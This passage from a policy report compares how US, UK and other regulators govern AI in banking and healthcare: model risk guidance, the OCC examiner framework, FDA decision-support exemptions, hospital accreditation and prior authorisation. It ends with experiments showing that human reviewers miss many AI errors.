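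Several of the other changes give banks more discretion. The frequency of validation now depends on the model, and the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that it did not require them to validate models every year. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation. This is true, but a reviewer who reports to the head of lending may find it hard to review a lending model rigorously.

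The largest change is that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, the agencies add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its default score therefore can't object on that ground alone and has to argue that the omission was unsafe.

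The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew several older documents, including a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models and the model risk booklet from its examiners' handbook.

### The dispute over generative AI

Another footnote, which caused most of the argument, calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both from the guidance. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so a bank that builds a default score with machine learning should follow it, but a generative assistant that writes the memo around that score is excluded. The assistant would probably have been excluded even without the footnote, since it produces text and the definition requires "quantitative estimates". The agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls for excluded tools under its own risk management.

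American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), another opinion column, defends the exclusion as realistic. It argues that validation before deployment is "nearly impossible" because vendors update their models continuously and staff find unplanned uses, and that banks should treat the footnote as a challenge rather than a reprieve. "Nearly impossible" seems too strong, since a bank can run a memo assistant on 300 old loan files before release, much as it would test a score. It can't assume that the result still holds after the vendor's next update, which is a reason to test more often.

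The column on unanswered questions is more critical. It accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly and that applying it rigidly was slowing sensible projects. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change for roughly the same reasons. But the column criticizes the agencies for removing the old framework without replacing it. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent validator. When agents work in a chain, each one's output becomes the next one's input, and a bank can have a named owner for every agent but nobody responsible for an error that passes through all of them.

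Regulators have given a practical reason for holding back formal guidance. According to The Daily Record (2026), three people familiar with the matter said AI was moving much faster than the usual cycle of learning and rulemaking, so guidance could soon be out of date. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were "relying on existing risk-management frameworks" for AI. This defence is awkward because the agencies had taken generative AI out of the best-known of those frameworks a month earlier. Harker (2026) takes a view closer to Bowman's, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use.

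In April the agencies said they would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, treated this as the most important news because it would give banks a chance to shape what came next. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December. In mid-September, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described a federal gap.

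Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the regulators on agentic AI. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator's demand may matter more, because adding generative AI to the April guidance would change little if examiners find it hard to criticise banks that ignore it.

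### The OCC's guide for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap on its own by issuing Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. The title is misleading because, following an executive order from September, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, including simple chatbots. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the rest. The OCC wrote it with the help of AI and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved the result.

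The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six pillars. Human control and cybersecurity each appear under two.

| Pillar | What the examiner looks at | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unsafe or unauthorised actions | Human control, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
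| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | Governance, human control, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit |

A bank may classify a system by the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much of the deciding and acting has passed from people to the system. Technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. This is a clear improvement on the agencies' April definition of a model, which excluded deterministic rule-based software regardless of how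 much money it could move.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the framework's components. Under "purpose", a bank may record what the system is and isn't for, who can start it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person has to review or suspend it. The bank may repeat this after any material change. Under "resilience", it may test whether staff can detect a failure, shut the system down and carry on without it. That includes failures involving outside agents, such as one a customer sends to deal with the bank.

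The OCC provides for both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control. It describes a human-on-the-loop as having "authority and practical ability to intervene", which is a demanding standard if an examiner reads it literally. An employee watching a dashboard while an agent sends 50 messages a minute has the authority to stop the agent, but can hardly stop any particular message. The OCC says that which form of control a bank uses may depend on factors including operating volume, consequences, autonomy and reversibility.

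On monitoring, the OCC suggests looking at both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. A bank can estimate average performance by sampling, but it needs other methods for rare events. Suppose a bank produces 2,000 credit memos a year and the assistant leaves out a crucial loan condition in one of every 5,000. The bank should expect 0.4 such memos a year and has a 67% chance of having none in a given year. Even if staff checked every memo perfectly, they would learn very little from a year without an omission. They would learn more from near misses, deliberately difficult test files and incidents at other banks that use the same product.

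In the April guidance, the agencies described it as sound practice to assess model risk in aggregate, including the risk that several models depend on the same data or assumptions. In November the OCC took care not to imply "any requirement to aggregate" AI risk, which is in tension with that guidance. But shared dependence is a particular problem with generative AI. If a bank's memo assistant, fraud summaries and complaint replies all run on one vendor's language model, one bad update can damage all three at once.

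The OCC's framework presents nearly everything as something a bank "may" or "could" do. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define how much AI risk they will accept. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, adds that banks typically comply closely with such guidance although it isn't binding. They will probably do so here too, because compliance officers who know which questions an examiner may ask will prepare the answers.

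### State examiners

The OCC framework covers only the banks that the OCC supervises. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September 2026 their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use for AI. State-supervised banks account for less than 79% of customers and loans, because many of the largest banks are national banks under the OCC.

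The state guide came out seven weeks before the OCC's and covers generative AI. PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes it as a first attempt to define AI oversight inside financial technology companies as well as banks. It is probably the most relevant of the three American documents for a small state-chartered bank such as First Internet, because the OCC does not supervise First Internet, and the April guidance is largely not aimed at banks of that size and does not cover the bank's agents.

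### Regimes outside the United States

British and Canadian regulators also start from model risk, but they define a model more broadly. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024. Its definition includes models with qualitative outputs, so a bank would find it hard to argue that a memo assistant is outside the definition just because it writes prose. The authority also expects banks to consider applying the relevant controls to rule-based methods that materially affect decisions, which is close to the opposite of the American exclusion. A named senior manager must take responsibility for the whole framework. SS1/23 applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, which most small banks lack.

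Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning and covers any output that counts as "results", not just estimates. The guideline applies to insurers as well as banks and has no size threshold like the American one, though smaller institutions can do less.

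Singapore and Thailand wrote guidelines specifically for AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's draft guidelines, released for consultation in November 2025, cover all financial institutions and include generative AI and agents. Under the draft, a firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use on impact, complexity and reliance, meaning how much the firm depends on the system's output. The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy guidelines on AI risk for financial service providers tie the degree of human involvement to the risk of each use.

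In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion to national supervisors on how existing insurance law applies to AI that the EU AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. The Act classes pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance as high-risk, so the opinion mainly concerns uses such as claims handling, fraud detection and motor insurance. EIOPA asks for human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy in proportion to the risk, but the opinion creates no new duties. After two years, EIOPA plans to look at how supervisors are applying it.

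### The credit memo assistant under these texts

Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that the OCC uses to classify a system. The table applies them to two versions of the credit memo assistant, both built on the same language model.

| Factor | Drafts the memo only | Also updates the borrower's file and requests documents |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of the decision | A loan decision, through the committee | The same, plus wrong entries in the bank's records |
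| Reversibility | The officer can correct the draft before signing | Staff can correct the file if they notice; they can't unsend a request |
| Customer and financial impact | A bad loan or a wrong refusal | The same, plus mistaken demands on the borrower |
| Autonomy | None on paper | Acts between human approvals |
| Data sensitivity | Confidential company accounts | The same |
| Explainability | Staff can trace figures, but not why the draft stressed one risk over another | The same, and staff also need a log of every action |
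| Provenance | A vendor's model with undisclosed training data | The same |
| Permission scope | Reads files | Reads and changes files, and sends messages |
| Interdependencies | The committee uses the memo | Every system that reads the file uses its entries |

The second version belongs in a higher tier, although the model is no better or worse. The bank might require an officer to approve any request before it goes outside the bank, but let the assistant update internal files while someone monitors the changes and can undo them.

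The first version is harder to place in a risk tier. A bank could reasonably put it in a low tier because it closely resembles the OCC's own example of the lesser risk, a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. But that ignores the draft's influence on a committee that reads nothing else, which is also a transfer of agency. The April guidance would have supported a higher tier had it applied, because a bank measures exposure by the business that depends on the output, and here that could be the entire commercial loan book.

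Singapore's term "reliance" comes closest to describing the problem, and any bank can measure it. The bank could record how often officers change a figure or conclusion in the assistant's draft, and how often the committee opens the underlying accounts. It could also give officers some files without the draft and see whether they recommend the same loans. If the recommendations differ noticeably, the assistant is influencing decisions, and the bank should tier it accordingly.

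The tier then determines how much testing and monitoring the assistant gets, but not how accurate it has to be. The April guidance refers to performance thresholds that the bank sets itself and gives no acceptable error rate, per figure or per memo.

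## What health regulators and accreditors ask for in writing

In American healthcare, the written requirements for clinical software depend mainly on whether it is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence before a device is sold and reports of harm afterwards, while other clinical software is mostly covered by voluntary guidance for hospitals. Software can often avoid being classed as a device by letting clinicians check its advice. The law then relies on clinicians to review that advice, but doesn't require anyone to measure how well they do it.

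### When clinical software is a medical device

US law counts almost any product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as a device, which would cover most software that advises doctors. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads that exemption, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that it replaced a 2022 version. Exempt software has to meet four criteria:

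1. **Data.** It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns, such as the repeated readings of a continuous glucose monitor.
2. **Medical information.** It works from the kind of information clinicians discuss with each other or with patients, such as symptoms or a single test result, and from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. **Support.** It informs a healthcare professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify.
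4. **Independent review.** It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Until 2026, software exempt from the FDA's device rules could only offer a list of treatment options, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now says it won't enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

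| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
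| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |

The software in the right-hand column reads a different kind of data or leaves less time for someone to check the result, but it is not necessarily less accurate.

The condition that only one option is appropriate is hard to enforce. Exempt software needs no application, so the developer is the first to judge whether the condition is met. A single answer doesn't show that it is, because software that has wrongly ruled out the alternatives will also give only one. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that the changes let more products reach the market without FDA review, which seems right.

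### How independent review shifts error control to the clinician

The FDA recommends that developers whose software is meant to meet the independent-review criterion state what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and validated it, what data they used and what results they got. The output should show anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data.

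One reason the FDA gives for this approach is automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because nothing prompted them (an error of omission). Both errors are more likely under time pressure, so the FDA does not accept that anyone can independently review advice on an urgent decision. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore counts as a medical device even if it uses only ordinary medical records.

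For less urgent decisions, documentation can determine whether software counts as a device. One of the FDA's examples is software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. It is a device because its developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the development and validation data, or the variables that most influenced each recommendation. If the developer disclosed these, the software could become exempt even if its recommendations stayed the same.

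The criterion therefore sorts software mainly by how easily a clinician can check it, rather than by accuracy. Suppose one program is wrong in 2% of cases but doesn't show its reasoning, while another is wrong in 10% but documents everything. The more accurate program is a device, while the other may be exempt. The second program's developer should disclose its validation results, but the FDA sets no minimum for them. Doctors would have to catch 80% of the second program's errors to match the first program's uncorrected error rate of 2%.

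The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to see whether their software meets the criterion. Such testing could show that clinicians understand the explanation when they read it, but not that they will keep reading it after months of mostly correct advice.

Language models make the problem harder, because they can write a convincing justification that has little to do with how they produced the answer. A doctor can still check that justification against the patient's record and a clinical guideline. It is much harder to notice a diagnosis the model left out, which is the error of omission the FDA describes.

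### What device makers have to show

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process, and the highest-risk devices need full premarket approval, with evidence of safety and effectiveness. For diagnostic software, the evidence is often a test of accuracy on past cases. A 510(k) application doesn't always need a clinical trial, so clearance may provide little evidence of how doctors perform with the software.

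There is also less guidance on such evidence now. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The decision-support guidance that the agency reissued on 29 January still refers readers to the withdrawn document.

Updates are a problem because the evidence for clearance applies to the version the maker tested. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some updates in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. In the plan, the maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks and benefits.

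For example, the maker of software that looks for blood clots on lung scans might want to retrain it for new scanners. Its plan could allow release only if the new version finds at least 92% of the clots in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. An update that passes needs no new application, but extending the software to children probably would need one, because the plan can't be used to change what the device is for.

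A change control plan goes further than most of the bank rules because the maker has to commit to a test before knowing the result. But if the maker tries twenty retrained versions on the same scans, one may pass by luck, so it needs fresh test cases from time to time. A plan is also difficult for a company that builds on another firm's language model, since the company may not know when or how that model changes.

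After release, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions that hurt nobody, so the maker may never learn of an error that a doctor catches. The FDA can require continued performance studies for particular devices, but makers have no general duty to keep measuring their devices' accuracy.

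On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices already on the market. According to Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, the agency wanted "current, practical approaches", including ways to detect drift in a device's inputs and outputs. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* adds that the questions covered performance metrics, how long to measure them and the use of expert reviewers. The request followed an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024 and closed on 1 December 2025. A request for comments creates no duties, and such basic questions suggest that the FDA had no settled standard for deciding when a device's performance had declined.

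### What accreditors ask of hospitals

Hospitals also use many tools that never go through FDA review. The main document on these tools comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies. CHAI (2025) announced it on 17 September 2025 as the first part of their joint work.

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers AI used for care, paperwork and billing. Its seven elements are governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. After buying the tool, the hospital should keep testing it locally and arrange for the vendor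 to give notice of updates that might require an extra check.

Joint Commission and CHAI recommend doing those checks more often for tools closer to patient care, so tools that inform clinical decisions should be checked more often than those that help with documentation. Less frequent checks make sense for appointment letters, but they are risky for AI scribes, which may be classed as documentation tools. The next doctor may base a decision on a scribe's note, and 5.3% of the drafts that UC Davis physicians rated contained a potentially serious error.

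Joint Commission and CHAI also ask hospitals to report AI safety events, without identifying themselves or their patients, to an independent organisation that can share the lessons. Pooling reports this way could help reveal rare errors. If an AI scribe makes a particular dangerous mistake once in 50,000 notes, a clinic that produces 5,000 notes a year would have about one case a decade, while a hundred such clinics would together have about ten a year. But reporting is voluntary, and someone has to notice the mistake first.

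None of this is a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need in order to bill insurers. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) suggests that the guidance may still affect liability, since courts could use it to judge whether a hospital took reasonable care. It also suggests that many hospitals may find the guidance aspirational. In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification. According to 24x7's *Joint Commission releases voluntary responsible use AI healthcare certification*, the standards cover five areas, and event reporting no longer has its own heading. Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) notes that the programme doesn't evaluate individual products. Certification shows that a hospital has a process for finding errors, but the hospital's AI scribe may still make many.

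### The repeal of AI disclosure rules for record systems

A hospital can test a tool better if it knows how the vendor built it. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required vendors of certified electronic record systems to disclose 31 facts, called "source attributes", about the predictive tools they supply. These facts include who funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the training data and the validation results. Certified systems support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

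The disclosure requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised the repeal on 26 October. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the programme will also no longer require vendors to manage the risks of these tools, which included monitoring for drift. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule removes only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but ONC did not keep the disclosure requirement.

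Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a healthcare AI site, reports ONC's reasons, which were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, compliance was expensive, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee AI tools. This objection is strong because a safety committee might read the disclosure once before purchase and again after an incident, and counting doctors' clicks would miss both readings.

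ONC's argument that the FDA is responsible for safety holds for some tools. Nonalgorithmic gives sepsis alerts, which the FDA classes as devices, as an example of software covered by the disclosure rule. The argument doesn't hold for exempt software, a group the FDA had in practice enlarged nine months earlier. The anti-discrimination rules require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools, but they don't address errors that affect everyone equally.

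A developer that wants the decision-support exemption still has a reason to publish much of this information, because the FDA recommends similar disclosures for independent review. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again after every update, which seems sound because the developer may never have to show its disclosures to the FDA.

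### Who may refuse to pay for care

Health payers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning they decide whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare coverage to older and disabled Americans, must base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. They may use an algorithm to help, but a physician or other suitable health professional must review any refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

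Several states have similar laws for the insurers they regulate. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas bars automated systems from making such refusals. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, using independent judgement. These laws generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage.

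When only people can refuse requests, software approves the clear cases and refers the rest, much as in the selective prediction described earlier. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI for prior authorisation in six states, gives some idea of the effect. According to Nonalgorithmic, the software in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the others. Out of every 1,000 requests, 380 went to clinicians, who approved 220 of them.

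Clinicians therefore approved 58% of the cases that the software had not approved. The software may have passed those 220 cases on because it couldn't settle them, rather than judged them wrongly. But without the review, a payer that treated every non-approval as a refusal would have turned down all 220. The figures can't show whether the remaining 160 refusals were right. Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the pilot's six vendors in the first three months, partly over refusals that appeared inaccurate. Vendors earn part of their fee from the savings on refused care.

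A clinician's signature also doesn't prove that the clinician examined the case, and lawsuits against several insurers centre on whether clinicians did. A payer could provide better evidence by recording how long each review took and how often the clinician overruled the software. A very low overrule rate would be as ambiguous as the unchanged notes at UC Davis, so the payer would also need an independent review of some refusals.

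### The British position

Britain has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) usually treats decision-support software as a device if it applies automated reasoning to a patient's data, even a simple calculation. But the makers of many low-risk devices can register them by declaring that they meet the rules, without an outside assessment. Britain therefore regulates a larger share of this software than America does, but some of it gets little scrutiny before registration.

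Britain is more explicit about makers' duties after a device is released. Since June 2025, makers have had to plan and run surveillance throughout a device's life and report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

Even with a wide definition, it can be unclear whether an AI scribe is a device. NHS England advised in April 2025 that software that only transcribes speech was probably not a device, but that software that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation probably was. Yet all 27 scribes in Stanciuc's count were outside device regulation.

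### One language model in three jobs

Suppose an American hospital uses the same language model to write visit notes, suggest diagnoses to doctors, and prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval. The table shows how the duties might differ for each use.

| | Note-taker | Diagnostic adviser | Autonomous prescriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device status | Probably not a device | Exempt if it meets all four criteria | Device, because it replaces the doctor's judgement |
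| Evidence before use | Whatever the hospital asks for | A description of validation that lets doctors review the advice | An application to the FDA |
| Updates | The contract decides | The developer revises its explanation | A new application for significant changes, unless an approved plan covers them |
| After release | Voluntary local monitoring | The same | Mandatory reports of serious harm and some malfunctions |
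| Last check before an error reaches the patient | The doctor who signs the note | The doctor who makes the diagnosis | Automated guardrails, and perhaps a pharmacist |

Small changes can move the model into another column. If the note-taker also analysed the sound of a patient's cough to diagnose bronchitis, it would be a device. The adviser could be exempt when it suggests causes of long-term fatigue in a clinic, but a device when it looks for heart attacks in the emergency department. It would also be a device if it advised patients directly.

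The duties increase with the model's autonomy, but the number of errors also depends on how often staff use it. If the note-taker drafts 100,000 notes a year, 5,300 of them would contain a serious error at the UC Davis rate. An adviser that doctors consult 2,000 times a year and that is wrong 10% of the time would make 200 errors before anyone corrected them. A wrong diagnosis may do more harm than a wrong line in a note, but the hospital has good reason to monitor the note-taker more closely than the rules require.

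Software that prescribes also has to satisfy state laws on who may prescribe. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews some existing prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If they found no errors, the 3/*n* rule would put the error rate below 1.2%, assuming the doctors missed nothing. At 1.2%, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 errors. Utah can waive its own rules for the pilot, but it can't decide whether the software is a device under federal law.

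## Controlled experiments on human reviewers

The estimate for Utah's prescription pilot assumed that the doctors who checked the software's renewals caught every error. Researchers can test that kind of assumption by giving reviewers AI output with known errors and counting how many they miss. In most of these experiments, reviewers missed a large share of the errors, and the remedies tried so far have had modest or inconsistent effects.

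### Trained physicians and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written case descriptions (*vignettes*) and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference works. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

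Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. Viewing the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors. The effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points, because three of the six recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If the two groups scored the same on those three cases, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

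Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect. The comparison group also got good advice rather than no advice, so some of the 14-point difference comes from help that the other group didn't receive. A hospital therefore can't tell from this trial whether its doctors would do better with the tool switched off.

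The trial also can't show that the problem is specific to AI, because wrong information from any source might have had the same effect. There is some evidence that it would. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from an AI system for some and from a human expert for others. Accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both groups.

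In a hospital that relies on doctors to catch errors, the cause of a missed error affects the choice of remedy, though not the harm. If doctors are vulnerable to wrong advice in general, a quick way to check the advice will probably help them more than a course on the weaknesses of language models.

### Errors that doctors sent to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a more routine task, answering patients' messages. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send, according to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening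 complication of diabetes) mistaken for a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and the average physician missed two thirds of them. Only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each erroneous draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one in five edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that monitors how much its doctors edit is therefore not measuring how many errors they catch. The editing figures from UC Davis Health have the same weakness.

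If doctors caught only a third of the roughly 400 serious errors that the UC Davis drafts may have contained, about 270 would have reached patients' records. They may well have caught more, because they had been in the room and could check the visit notes against memory, whereas the physicians in the experiment had never met the patients.

With 20 physicians and four errors, the catch rate is uncertain. The study also had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how often doctors would make the same mistakes unaided. A busy doctor could easily give outdated vaccine advice, for example. Doctors seem to treat the drafts more warily in live pilots. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that they made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used.

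### Medical images

Sánchez reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

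*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* studied trainee radiologists, who chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of assessments when the AI's risk estimate was sound and in 67.3% when it was wrong. Juniors were also the most affected in this study, with accuracy dropping markedly among early-stage trainees but staying stable among advanced ones. A hospital that has its most junior staff check AI output is choosing the people most likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

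Warning people that a system is unreliable doesn't seem to be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers warned them about the system.

Taib and colleagues studied omissions in an experiment also reported by Sánchez. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The experiment included unaided reading, so unlike Qazi's trial, it can show that the tool made readers worse on those cases. However, it was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

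An experiment with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also found that correct AI advice made a correct decision much more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached without AI. AI can therefore improve a hospital's decisions on average, as large mammography trials suggest, and still worsen them when the software is wrong.

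### Lending and hiring

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on financial staff, which examined discrimination rather than planted mistakes. Most of the researchers worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They ran the experiment in three steps.

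1. They asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. To stand in for borrowing, each applicant received play money worth €4.30, which tripled, and then decided how much to return to the lender. To stand in for work, each added up as many sums as possible in five minutes.
2. They trained models to predict who would repay well or add well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality as inputs, and a "fair" version left them out.
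3. They asked 1,411 banking and hiring professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between two applicants, 12 times each. Some had no AI, some had the fair version and some had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals followed the two versions equally often, although the researchers had told them which one they had and warned that relying on the generic version might lead them to discriminate. Neither version influenced individual choices much. When the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time.

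That was still enough to change which applicants the professionals chose. Professionals without AI tended to favour women when applicants were otherwise alike. The fair version of the AI removed that tendency, and the generic version, which favoured men, reversed it. The generic version also shifted choices against Italian applicants, while the fair version did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that these professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard advice from a machine, rather than automation bias. The result suggests that scepticism alone will not solve the problem. These reviewers were sceptical and well informed, but they were equally sceptical of both systems, so their scepticism did not separate good advice from bad.

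Participants also had a reason to follow the discriminatory version, because it predicted better and better predictions meant higher pay. In the lending task, its measured accuracy was 91.7%, against 84.5% for the fair version. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Bank staff with lending targets may have a similar incentive.

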